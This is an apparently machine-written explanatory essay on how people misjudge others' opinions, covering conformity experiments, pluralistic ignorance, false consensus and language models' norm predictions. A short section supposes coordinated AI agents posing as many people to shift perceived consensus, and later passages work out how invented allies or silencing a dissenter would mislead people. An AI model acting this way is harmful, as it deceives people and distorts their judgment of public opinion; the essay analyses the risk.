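# How AI can manipulate perceived social consensus, and how stable beliefs about norms are

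## What people believe about the opinions of others

A norm belief is a person's belief about what others in a group do, think or approve of. People rely on such beliefs when they decide how to dress for a funeral or which political opinions to keep quiet at work, but the beliefs are often wrong. Suppose an office of 100 people has an unwritten rule that staff answer work messages in the evening. Seventy of them privately dislike the rule, but each person guesses that only 30 do. The 70 keep quiet because each expects little sympathy for a complaint, so everyone keeps answering messages in the evening.

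"I dislike this rule" is a first-order belief, the person's own opinion. "Most of my colleagues are happy with it" is a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. A descriptive norm is what people believe most of the group does, and an injunctive norm is what they believe most of the group approves or disapproves of. The office staff are right about the descriptive norm, since their colleagues do answer in the evening, but wrong about the injunctive one.

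In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished what people commonly do from what they approve of, because the two influence behaviour for different reasons. Common behaviour is evidence of what is sensible to do, whereas approval and disapproval bring social rewards and penalties. In one experiment, they either cleaned the floor of a hospital car park or covered it with litter, left a handbill on each windscreen, and watched what returning drivers did with it. On the littered floor 41% dropped the handbill, compared with 11% on the clean floor. The difference was larger when an assistant first dropped a handbill in front of the driver (54% against 6%) than when the assistant merely walked past (32% against 14%). Cialdini and his colleagues concluded that the assistant's littering had drawn attention to the floor, and so to what most people seemed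 to do there, although the researchers had put the litter down themselves and nobody had spoken in favour of littering. Simple imitation would have raised littering on the clean floor too, and drivers' reasoning that one more piece of paper does little harm on a dirty floor would not explain why the assistant's littering widened the difference.

### True share and perceived share

Let *p* be the true share of a group that holds some view, and *qᵢ* the share that person *i* thinks holds it. That second number is the person's perceived consensus. Write *q* for the average of *qᵢ* across the group. The gap is then

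*g* = *q* − *p*

and in the office it is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40: people underestimate the dislike of the rule by 40 percentage points. An average can hide errors that cancel out. If half the office guessed 50% and the other half 90%, *q* would equal *p* exactly, although every single person was wrong by 20 points. It is therefore worth reporting the average size of the individual errors, |*qᵢ* − *p*|, next to *g*.

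"The Rules We Live By", the opening chapter of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), describes a real case from Oregon in the early 1970s. All the landlords a researcher interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple (*p* = 1.00), but they estimated that only half of other landlords would (*q* = 0.50). The value of *p* may be too high, because it is also based on what landlords told an interviewer, and some may have wanted to appear tolerant.

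Both numbers also depend on which group the question is about. In *Recommended to you*, Geber and Stahel (2026) asked 1,021 people about engaging with the issue of "digital immortality" (chatbots or avatars that imitate the dead), and asked separately about norms in their own social circle and among social media users. Participants who thought such engagement was normal were more inclined to engage, and the link was stronger for norms in their own circle. In the experiment, participants saw a post endorsing or opposing digital immortality, either unlabeled or with a label such as "most read" or a friend's recommendation. The labels did not change perceived norms, so a popularity cue does not automatically shift what people think is normal, and the link between norm beliefs and intentions remains a correlation that could run in either direction.

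### Norms that rest on expectations

Bicchieri's theory explains why the gap matters for behaviour. She holds that a social norm's existence "depends on a sufficient number of people believing that it exists" and expecting others to follow it. The formal definition in *The Rules We Live By* concerns a rule *R*, a population, and a type of situation in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. *R* is a social norm if a large enough part of the population meets two conditions:

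- They know that *R* exists and applies to situations of this type.
- They prefer to conform to *R*, provided that they believe enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and also believe that enough others expect them to conform (a normative expectation). For some people the normative expectation suffices; others must also believe that those who expect conformity want it and may punish or reward.

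People who meet both conditions are conditional followers. They become actual followers once they believe the required expectations hold. A norm can therefore exist even when nobody obeys it, as long as enough people would obey if they thought others did. Empirical expectations correspond to the descriptive norm and normative expectations to the injunctive one. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso class empirical expectations as first-order beliefs, since they are about behaviour, and normative expectations as second-order beliefs.

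The word "prefer" is important here, and Bicchieri explains it with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players receive 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player who cares only about the money defects whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then exploiting a cooperator, and being exploited last. Suppose, for illustration, that these outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to that person, and let *c* be the probability they assign to the other player cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 3*c* on average, and defecting is worth *c* + 2(1 − *c*), or 2 − *c*, so cooperating is better whenever *c* is above one half. A person with the same values may therefore cooperate or defect, depending on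 what they believe the other player will do.

Other values would put the line elsewhere, and Bicchieri likewise allows each person their own threshold for how many others are "enough". A norm depends on whether people believe their threshold has been reached, so it can survive with very little private support. In her example, many women in a community dislike wearing a veil, but each sees the others wearing one and takes this as a sign of their religious conviction. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and the office is another example of it.

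Bicchieri accepts that people mostly do not work this out before they act. She offers the definition as a "rational reconstruction" and treats the beliefs and preferences in it as dispositions that become visible when something upsets them. For example, someone who tells the truth out of habit may never have asked whether they would still do so in a society of liars. If they would not, their preference for telling the truth is conditional, even if they have never thought about it.

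The theory also implies that changing perceived consensus will not always change behaviour. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to, so a false report about how many people brush theirs would presumably not change her habit. Even when people hold the relevant expectations, they may not do what the norm prescribes. She cites an anthropologist's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who recognised the norm of reciprocity but repaired their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and leave them in debt.

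### Two reasons to follow a majority

People may conform to a majority because it may be right or because it may punish those who disagree. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, called these two reasons informational and normative influence, terms psychologists still use. Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to what others expect, which keeps their goodwill. A person under normative influence may "say things which one disbelieves".

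Either can be reasonable. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* points out that someone who combines their own information with what they can observe of other people's choices may sensibly end up following the crowd. It also gives the example of a medical assistant who follows a senior physician's advice and may be deferring to expertise or to power, though an observer could hardly tell which.

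Deutsch and Gerard adapted the best-known experiment on conformity. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated one male student at a time among a group, usually of seven to nine others, who were secretly working for him. Everyone had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. In 12 of 18 rounds the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer, and all but one of them spoke before the student. The 123 students tested this way answered wrongly in 36.8% of those rounds. People who judged the lines without hearing anyone else were wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group, and about another quarter did so in at least eight of the 12 rounds.

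Both kinds of influence affected the students in that room. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes interviews held afterwards. Some students had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right, while others had taken their disagreement for a personal defect that they had to hide. When Asch let 14 students write their answers down while the majority still spoke aloud, errors fell to 12.5%. That suggests that much of the original effect came from having to contradict people to their faces. The written version does not isolate informational influence, though, because all but one of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's.

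In Asch's experiments, enlarging the majority beyond three people had little effect. Participants gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, 31.8% against three, and 31.2% against 15. Errors fell sharply when someone else dissented. One truthful ally cut them to a quarter of their level under a unanimous majority, and even a dissenter whose answers were worse than the majority's cut them to 9%. At least in a small room, a few people can therefore exert nearly as much pressure as a crowd if they all agree. These numbers don't show how many people it would take in an online forum with thousands of members.

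Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences. Some of their 101 students repeated Asch's task face to face with accomplices. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw lights on a panel that supposedly showed the other participants' answers. An assistant controlled the lights, so this majority did not exist. In the 24 rounds where the majority answered wrongly, students made an average of 7.08 errors face to face and 5.92 behind the partitions. Students behind the partitions still made more errors than people judging alone. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to informational influence, but many of these students had not understood that their answers were anonymous.

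Other students, also behind partitions, were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Their average rose to 12.47 errors, even though going along with a wrong answer hurt their group's chances. Seven of the 15 said, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the others. Students made fewer errors when they wrote down their own answers before seeing anyone else's. Those who wrote on paper averaged between 1.37 and 2.52 errors, depending on the condition, and those who wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each round averaged 3.90.

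Later researchers have mostly replicated the Asch effect, though its strength varies. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* mentions a British attempt from 1980 that found almost no conformity. In their own replication, with 202 students in Bern, Franzen and Mader found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when each correct answer earned a Swiss franc. They then asked the same students political questions. When asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72% said yes after the accomplices had all said yes, and 29% after they had all said no. Across five such questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points.

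That is a large effect, but the students were speaking aloud among strangers about matters many of them had perhaps thought little about. We can't tell from the experiment whether they changed their minds or only their answers. Asch had the same doubt about earlier studies, and wondered whether their victories had been "scored only on paper". Researchers in those studies had told people what a large group of their peers thought, often inventing the consensus, and then watched them revise their opinions.

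### Where AI agents come in

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, for instance by running a social media account. A bot is any account that software operates, even software without a language model, such as a program that reposts one slogan every hour.

To study conformity, Asch had to recruit and rehearse a majority, and Deutsch and Gerard had to simulate one with electrical signals. AI agents can pose as many different people who each argue in their own words, and a coordinated group of them, known as an AI swarm, could do so for months. Researchers already compare the perceived and true shares of AI agents who hold a view. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) compares each agent's guess about the group's private decision with the private decisions that the other agents recorded.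 In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the true share was 0.80, and three models' average estimates of it lay between 0.42 and 0.66.

With people, the question is whether AI agents can change *q* while *p* stays the same, so that perceived consensus changes without private opinions changing first, and how to measure this. A survey would need to cover both opinions and estimates of others' opinions, because opinions alone would not reveal the change and estimates alone would not show that opinions had stayed the same. In the office, a researcher would have to ask each person, before and after the agents act, what they think of the rule and how many of their colleagues they believe dislike it.

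## Pluralistic ignorance: when most people misjudge the majority

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly think that most others hold the opposite. In the office with the evening-message rule, for example, *p* is above one half while *q* is below it.

Researchers often use the term more loosely. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) defines it as an average difference between what the members of a group are like and what they think the other members are like. That would also cover an office where 90% dislike the rule and everyone guesses 60%. People there underestimate the majority but still know it exists, so anyone who was only waiting for majority support before complaining would complain.

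On either definition, pluralistic ignorance is a property of groups, because it requires many people to misjudge the others in the same direction. One employee who misjudges the others is not an example of it. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, points out that much research on perceived norms never checks whether the perceptions are accurate. That research therefore can't detect pluralistic ignorance.

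The idea goes back to the social psychologist Floyd Allport, who wrote in 1924 about an "illusion of universality of opinions". Allport argued that people need to know what their peers feel and do, but have to infer it from limited information. The term "pluralistic ignorance" first appeared in 1931, in a book Allport wrote with his student Daniel Katz. In a survey for his dissertation at Syracuse University, Katz had found that most White fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to exclude them. The members who favoured admission wrongly thought they were in the minority. Katz and Richard Schanck later described this kind of situation as one where "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes".

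### How the error sustains itself

In 1987, Miller and Cathy McFarland studied the case of a confusing lecture. When the lecturer invites questions, a student who is lost keeps quiet for fear of asking something stupid, sees no raised hands, and concludes that everyone else has understood. The other students are just as lost and reason the same way, so each one's silence misleads the rest.

The students know that their own silence hides confusion, yet they don't suspect the same of their neighbours. The first of Miller's two explanations is that people overestimate how much their feelings show. In one experiment, people who tried to hide that they were drinking something disgusting underestimated how well they had hidden it. A student who thinks their own confusion is obvious will take the calm faces nearby as a sign of understanding.

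The other explanation is that people recognise that others behave as they do but assume different motives. Miller and McFarland gave participants a confusing assignment and let them ask the experimenter for help. Those who admitted that embarrassment had stopped them from asking thought the others had kept quiet because they weren't confused. Nicole Shelton and Jennifer Richeson (2005) found a similar pattern among Black and White students, who attributed their own lack of contact with the other group to fear of rejection but the other group's to lack of interest.

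A group can also misjudge itself when nobody is hiding their views, if its most visible members are unusual. At Vassar College in the early 1970s, students overestimated how liberal their peers were, and the researcher attributed this to a vocal minority of very liberal students and staff. Hidden views and unusual visible members can reinforce each other. Someone who overestimates how many people agree with a loud minority may stop disagreeing with it in public, and that silence misleads the next person. Meeting more people helps if the problem is a skewed sample, but not if those people are also hiding their views.

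### Drinking at Princeton

The best-known modern evidence comes from four studies of drinking at Princeton University, which Deborah Prentice and Miller published in 1993. They asked students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. If a representative group of students judged their peers accurately, their answers to the two questions would have the same average. But in all four studies, students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student.

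In the second study, students also rated themselves as less comfortable than their friends, so the error wasn't confined to strangers. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, add that students overestimated both how permissive and how uniform their peers' opinions were. Overestimating uniformity could affect behaviour, because a single dissenter sharply reduced conformity in Asch's experiments.

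The third study followed students over a term. The men's own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, while the women's did not change. A majority can therefore come to hold a view that its members wrongly thought most others held. It is unclear how often this happens. If students generally adopted the norm they perceived, the gap between their own attitudes and their estimates of other students' attitudes should shrink over time, but Clayton Neighbors and colleagues (2006) found no change in overestimation over a similar period.

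In the fourth study, students who thought they were out of step with their peers also felt more alienated from campus life, although the difference was illusory. This was a correlation, so feeling alienated might instead make students feel different from their peers.

An earlier survey by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz (1986) shows how large the error can be. They gave students five statements about drinking and asked which best matched their own view and which best matched "the general campus attitude". According to Schroeder and Prentice, almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves, one that accepted occasional drunkenness if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% chose one of them for the campus. This comes close to the strict definition of pluralistic ignorance,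 since most students mistook a minority view for the prevailing one. The wording leaves some doubt, however, because a student could take "campus attitude" to mean the atmosphere at parties and judge that correctly.

These studies concern the injunctive norm, but people also misjudge how much others drink. *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use* cites a nationwide American study in which 71% of students overestimated their peers' consumption.

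### One vote, four explanations

Three other ideas are easy to confuse with pluralistic ignorance. Conformity means changing one's behavior or opinions to match a group. Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means publicly misrepresenting one's views because of social pressure. People who do this protect their reputation but give up the satisfaction of saying what they think. In the spiral of silence, which the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described in 1974, a vocal minority looks like the majority, people who disagree fall silent for fear of isolation, and their silence makes the minority look even larger.

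Suppose the office manager asks everyone who supports the evening rule to raise a hand, and all 100 people do. Seventy of them disliked the rule at the start of the year. A researcher then asks each person privately what they think now, how many colleagues they believe dislike the rule, and why they raised their hand. The answers would distinguish the four explanations:

| Explanation | Staff who now dislike the rule | Average guess at that number | Why opponents raised their hands |
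|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 10 | 10 | Seeing so many supporters convinced 60 of them that the rule was sensible |
| Preference falsification | 70 | 70 | They fear the manager |
| Pluralistic ignorance | 70 | 30 | They think few colleagues agree with them |
| Spiral of silence | 70 | 70 in January, 50 in February, 30 in March | At each monthly vote, more of them had gone quiet |

These concepts overlap in real cases. Asch's students who gave answers they knew to be wrong were both conforming and falsifying, and so are the opponents in the table who think few colleagues agree with them. But preference falsification doesn't require any mistake about other people. Staff who fear the manager may know that most colleagues share their view, and they would then learn nothing new from the published result of a secret ballot. Pluralistic ignorance can also exist without falsification, for example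 among employees who work from home, have never said anything about the rule, and have read only three enthusiastic messages about it. The spiral of silence is one way a group can reach pluralistic ignorance, but only repeated measurements would show that it had happened.

### How common such errors are

Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers that had asked people outside the laboratory about others' opinions, behaviour or characteristics, covering 434 perceptions and over a million observations. Their main analysis used 53 of the papers and counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth, to allow for noise. Only 20% of the perceptions were correct for more than half of respondents, and over 30% were wrong for more than three quarters.

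The errors were also mostly one-sided, so they don't cancel out in a group's average. Bursztyn and Yang divided the share of people who erred in the more common direction by the share who erred in the other, so 60 guesses below the truth and 24 above it would give a ratio of 2.5. The ratio exceeded 1.5 in about 80% of cases and 2.5 in almost half, while about 10% of cases were roughly symmetrical. In the United States, more than 11 times as many people overestimated the share of immigrants as underestimated it.

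Many of the questions were about other groups or about facts such as income, so these are not 434 cases of pluralistic ignorance. People also tend to be more accurate about their own group. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago reports in a summary of the review that more respondents were right about their own group than about outsiders on more than half of the topics compared. That comparison rests on a few papers, mostly about American politics. Bursztyn and Yang also acknowledge that researchers may be more likely to publish a study if it finds a misperception. Their figures show that large, one-sided errors are common on the topics researchers have chosen to study, but such errors might be less common in a random sample of topics.

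### Support for action on climate change

Researchers have found the same kind of error about climate change. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues (2022) documented it for climate policy in the United States, and Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) measured it in nationally representative samples from 125 countries. Andre's survey asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many of 100 other respondents in their country they thought would be willing to.

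*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) calculated the gap for 55 of these countries. People underestimated their compatriots' willingness by an average of 28 percentage points, ranging from 11 in the United Kingdom to 43 in Bosnia and Herzegovina. A 28-point underestimate makes any majority smaller than 78% look like a minority.

The same researchers ran a new survey of 3,653 people in 11 countries, this time about beliefs. They compared participants' guesses with a 2020 poll in which between 71% (Indonesia) and 88% (Brazil) said that human activity was partly or mainly responsible for climate change. People underestimated that share in every country, by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. This replicates the underestimation but not pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, because the typical participant still knew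 that most people accepted a human role in climate change. The average guess was about 67% even in Brazil, and it didn't fall below half in any of the 11 countries.

### Is the gap an artefact?

Part of the measured gap may come from how researchers ask. People may misreport their own views, which distorts *p*, or give vague guesses near the middle of the scale, which distorts *q*.

Take the guesses first. If someone mixes what they know with a pull towards 50%, their guess is

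*q* = (1 − *d*)*p* + 0.5*d*

where *d* is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. The gap *q* − *p* is then *d*(0.5 − *p*). Someone like this underestimates every majority and overestimates every minority, but even at full strength the pull takes the guess only as far as 50%. It can't make a majority look like a minority. In Bosnia and Herzegovina it could produce the 43-point gap only if at least 93% of people had said they were willing to pay, and every guess had ended up at 50%. Drift to the middle is therefore a poor explanation of the largest gaps in Andre's data.

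It is a better explanation of the 11-country results. Participants there had to divide 100% among five answers, one of them "don't know". Someone with no idea might give each answer 20%, for a total of 40% on the two answers that accept a human role. A pull towards 40% could account for the whole gap in Brazil. But it doesn't fit every detail. In China, about 23% of people thought that climate change was mainly caused by humans, and participants overestimated that share by 17 points, so their estimate was further from 20% than the true figure. Geiger and colleagues argue that culture matters as well as arithmetic, because countries with looser social norms had somewhat larger gaps in Andre's data after adjusting for actual willingness. But the estimated difference was about 3 points, and its credible interval included zero.

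Bursztyn and Yang checked their whole collection for signs that people mostly guess near the middle. If they did, they should have been right more often when the truth was near the middle, but they weren't. Errors also didn't depend systematically on whether researchers had paid people for accuracy, which suggests that carelessness is not the main cause. Researchers can also check by reversing the question. When one team asked about both highly educated and poorly educated immigrants, respondents underestimated immigrants' education either way.

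Random error is an even weaker explanation, because it would scatter guesses on both sides of the truth. In *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) also found that the language model Claude could predict average guesses across 125 countries with an average error of about 5 points, roughly as well as standard statistical models. This shows some regularity in the guesses, though a constant pull towards the middle would also produce regularity.

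Hidden views are harder to rule out. Someone may tell a researcher that they would pay to fight global warming because it sounds good and commits them to nothing. Katz's fraternity members may likewise have wanted to sound tolerant. In such cases, what people say about others may be closer to the truth than what they say about themselves. If a share *s* of respondents claim a view they don't hold, and nobody who holds the view denies it, the survey overstates *p* by *s* and exaggerates the underestimate by the same amount. To explain the whole 28-point gap, 28 in every 100 respondents would have to have falsely claimed they were willing to pay. That seems like a lot, but a smaller number could still explain a good part of the gap.

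The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Bursztyn and Yang report that studies of student protests in Hong Kong and of Saudi men's views on women working outside the home checked for it and found it was not a major problem. A study of social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic found it was a major problem.

One way to check is a list experiment. Half the participants see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their answer to the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.6, the difference of 0.7 means about 70% agree with it. To check willingness to pay, researchers could instead ask for an actual donation and see who gives.

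Neither method improves the guesses, and paying people to guess accurately doesn't make others' answers honest, so a convincing study needs both kinds of safeguard. In the office, a researcher could hold a secret ballot on the rule and offer a prize for the closest guess at the result, though this would work only if the staff believed the ballot was secret.

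## False consensus: when people assume others agree with them

In the 1931 book that introduced pluralistic ignorance, Katz and Allport also reported a seemingly opposite pattern, in which students who admitted to more cheating in exams expected more cheating from others. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, count more than a hundred later studies that found a similar link between people's own characteristics and their estimates of how common those characteristics are.

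The usual name for this is the false consensus effect. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, define it as overestimating how many others share one's beliefs, preferences and behaviours. But Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, who named it, meant something slightly different. Let *q*(yes) be the average estimate of a view's popularity among people who hold it, and *q*(no) the average estimate among people who reject it. The effect is the difference

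*f* = *q*(yes) − *q*(no)

and it exists whenever *f* is above zero, whatever the true share *p* is. Ross and his colleagues gave the example of a man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers. He knows that few people would do the same, and he shows the effect only if he thinks it slightly less rare than the rest of us do.

### The sandwich-board study

Ross and his colleagues first gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a supermarket asks a customer for permission to use their filmed remark in an advertisement. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then said what they would do themselves.

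To check that the result held for real choices, the researchers then asked each of 80 other students to walk around campus for 30 minutes wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get their course credit. They recorded their decision privately and then estimated how many others would agree to wear the board.

| Choice | Students who made it | Their average estimate | Estimate by those who chose otherwise | Difference (points) |
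|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the supermarket advertisement | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 |
| Pay a speeding fine without contesting it | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 |
| Vote against money for space exploration | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 8.9 |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (real choice) | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% | 17.5 |
| Wear "Repent" (real choice) | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% | 40.2 |

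The difference is positive in every row, but the students did not always overestimate their own side. Those who agreed to wear "Eat at Joe's" estimated that 61% would agree, when 70% did. Those who refused estimated that 57% would refuse, when only 30% did. The definition matters because a researcher who looked only for overestimates would have found the effect among the refusers and missed it among the wearers.

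In a further questionnaire, students' estimates differed in the direction of false consensus on 32 of 34 usable items, though the difference was often small. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade thought 63% of students shared that expectation, while those who didn't expect it estimated 35%. For everyday activities such as playing tennis, the estimates hardly differed.

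Ross and his colleagues suggested several causes. People mostly meet others like themselves, and they find it easier to imagine the choice they would make. They also fill in missing details of a situation, so a student who pictures a friendly film crew will be more willing to sign the release and will expect others to be willing too. A wish to feel normal may also contribute, but none of these causes requires it.

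### Why projecting from oneself can be rational

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reexamined the Stanford results and argued that the students may have reasoned correctly. A person's own answer is one observation from the group they belong to, so they should use it to estimate how others would answer if they know nothing else about the group.

Suppose that you consider every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Then you notice that you hold the view yourself. A random member of the group would do so with probability *p*, so your "yes" makes high values of *p* more plausible than low ones. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior, which is 1 everywhere, by *p*, and then rescale the result so that the total probability is 1. That gives a density of 2*p*, and the average value of *p* is now

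∫₀¹ *p* · 2*p* d*p* = 2/3

Someone who rejects the view multiplies by 1 − *p* instead, and gets

∫₀¹ *p* · 2(1 − *p*) d*p* = 1/3

Two people who start with the same beliefs and reason correctly therefore end up 33 points apart, even though at least one of them must be wrong about the true share. They are like two people who have each drawn one chip from the same urn, one blue and one red, without seeing the other's.

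With more observations the estimate becomes

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of answers you know, including your own, and *k* is how many of them are "yes". With *n* = *k* = 1 this is 2/3 again. Your own answer always shifts the estimate by 1/(*n* + 2), so its influence should shrink as you learn about others. If you know that eight other people are evenly split, your "yes" gives 6/11 and your "no" gives 5/11, a gap of only 9 points.

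The difference averaged 17 points across the four stories at Stanford and 29 points in the real sandwich-board study. Only the "Repent" board exceeded 33. The other gaps may still have been too large, because the uniform prior assumes complete ignorance and the students presumably knew something about their fellow students. The size of the gap they could justify depends on how much they knew, which Ross and his colleagues had not measured.

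### What people do with evidence about others

Krueger and Clement therefore gave participants the evidence directly. In one experiment, 97 students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated what percentage of people would agree. They also saw the answer of another person, supposedly picked at random. Statistically, the stranger's answer is as informative as the student's own. But the final estimates differed by 21 points depending on the student's own answer, and by less than 10 depending on the stranger's. When the two answers conflicted, every student had the same evidence, one "yes" and one "no". Yet students who had said "yes" estimated that 59% of people would agree, while those who had said "no" estimated 47%.

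In another experiment, students read about the Stanford sandwich board study, estimated how many participants had agreed to wear the board, and revised their estimates as they imagined meeting one, then three, then 20 participants who had all agreed. According to the formula, after 20 such answers, the estimates of students who would and wouldn't wear the board should differ by at most about 4 points. The actual gap was 20 points at the start and 15 at the end, and Krueger and Clement could not distinguish that decrease from chance. Even after imagining that 20 out of 20 participants had agreed, students who would have refused thought that 48% of people would also refuse.

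This is not what we would expect from people who follow Bayes' rule. Students given an urn of red and blue chips didn't follow it closely either. After drawing one blue chip, three quarters of them kept their estimate at 50%. They gave a single chip almost no weight, whereas participants in the sandwich-board task gave a great deal of weight to their own single answer.

Warnings didn't help much either. Krueger and Clement had 122 students estimate how many people agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire. Students who agreed with a statement gave estimates averaging 13 points higher than those who disagreed. Among students who had read an explanation of the bias and saw the correct figure after every estimate, the gap was 9 points, which was not a reliable improvement. Yet projecting their own answers onto others also made the students more accurate. Their estimates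 correlated only weakly with the true percentages, and the correlation nearly disappeared once the researchers controlled for the students' own answers.

These results support Dawes's view that people are right to treat their own responses as evidence about others, and Krueger and Clement's view that people give those responses too much weight, even when they have better evidence. The experiment with the stranger's answer is stronger evidence than the sandwich-board version, in which participants only imagined the 20 students and may have doubted that they were a random sample. Projection may also depend on the task. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 people alternated between making choices and predicting someone else's, and their own preferences did not significantly correlate with the ones they attributed to others. With so few participants, though, a modest correlation could have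 gone undetected.

### Both errors in one office

False consensus and pluralistic ignorance sound like opposites, but a group can show both at once. Take the office again, where 70 of 100 people dislike the evening-message rule. Suppose that everyone starts with a uniform prior, watches three colleagues answer messages without complaint, and wrongly counts all three as supporters. An opponent of the rule then knows of one opponent among four people and estimates (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33%. A supporter knows of none and estimates 1/6, or 17%. The average guess is

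*q* = 0.70 × 0.33 + 0.30 × 0.17 ≈ 0.28

The opponents' estimate is 17 points higher than the supporters', which is a false consensus effect. But the opponents are a majority who think they are a minority, which is pluralistic ignorance. Both can occur at once because *f* compares the two groups' estimates with each other, not with the true figure.

Projection alone could not have produced this result. Without the three silent colleagues, the average guess would be 57% (0.70 × 2/3 + 0.30 × 1/3), which is too low but still a majority. A majority can feel outnumbered only if something misleads its members enough to outweigh the evidence of their own opinion.

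This suggests that people with an unpopular view would be the easiest to convince that they are in the majority, since many of them think so already. The Stanford students who wanted to write the term paper in a group made up 20% of those asked but estimated their share at 54%. A few invented allies would confirm that estimate, and Krueger and Clement's results suggest that evidence to the contrary would have limited effect. The exception is someone like the tightrope walker, who knows that the choice is rare.

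Convincing people that they are alone should generally be harder, because their own opinion always counts as evidence against it. It is easiest where a silent majority already feels outnumbered. Five invented enthusiasts for the evening rule would lower an opponent's estimate from 33% to 2/11, or 18%. One colleague who openly complained would raise it to 3/7, or 43%, so a manipulator would also benefit from keeping that colleague quiet. Real changes would probably be smaller than the formula implies, because people give little weight to others' answers.

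### Do language models project too?

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models about 4,407 statements that 2,046 people had also rated. For each statement, they asked whether the model agreed and whether most other people would. The models' two answers were the same about 90% of the time.

The models seem to overestimate how often most people agree with them, rather than simply agreeing with most people and knowing it. On average, their own answers matched the human majority only about 72% of the time, and so did their predictions of the majority's answer. If errors in the answers and predictions were unrelated, a model's answer and its prediction would match in about 60% of cases (0.72² + 0.28²). By a rough calculation, a model with these average scores must predict that most people share its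 answer in about four fifths of the cases where they don't.

This looks like false consensus, but it doesn't prove that the model's own answer causes its estimate. A model that misreads a statement will get both answers wrong, and its "own" answer may be little more than a guess at what a typical person would write. A better test would be to change the model's own answer, for example by further training, and see whether its estimate of public opinion also changes.

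Testing copies of one model against each other doesn't work, because the comparison needs an outside population with real disagreement. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found that the copies underestimated how many others shared their preference by 3.8 to 18.5 points, the reverse of the usual human result. Bose considers this an artefact. The copies mostly gave the same answer, so the true share was close to 100%, but their estimates stayed near the modest majorities found among people. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 classic experiments, including the Stanford study, on ten models and found that the models reproduced the human results poorly overall.

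### How accurate the estimates are

AI models predict everyday social norms well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 555 combinations of a behaviour and a place, such as laughing at a job interview, which 555 Americans had rated from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 96% of participants.

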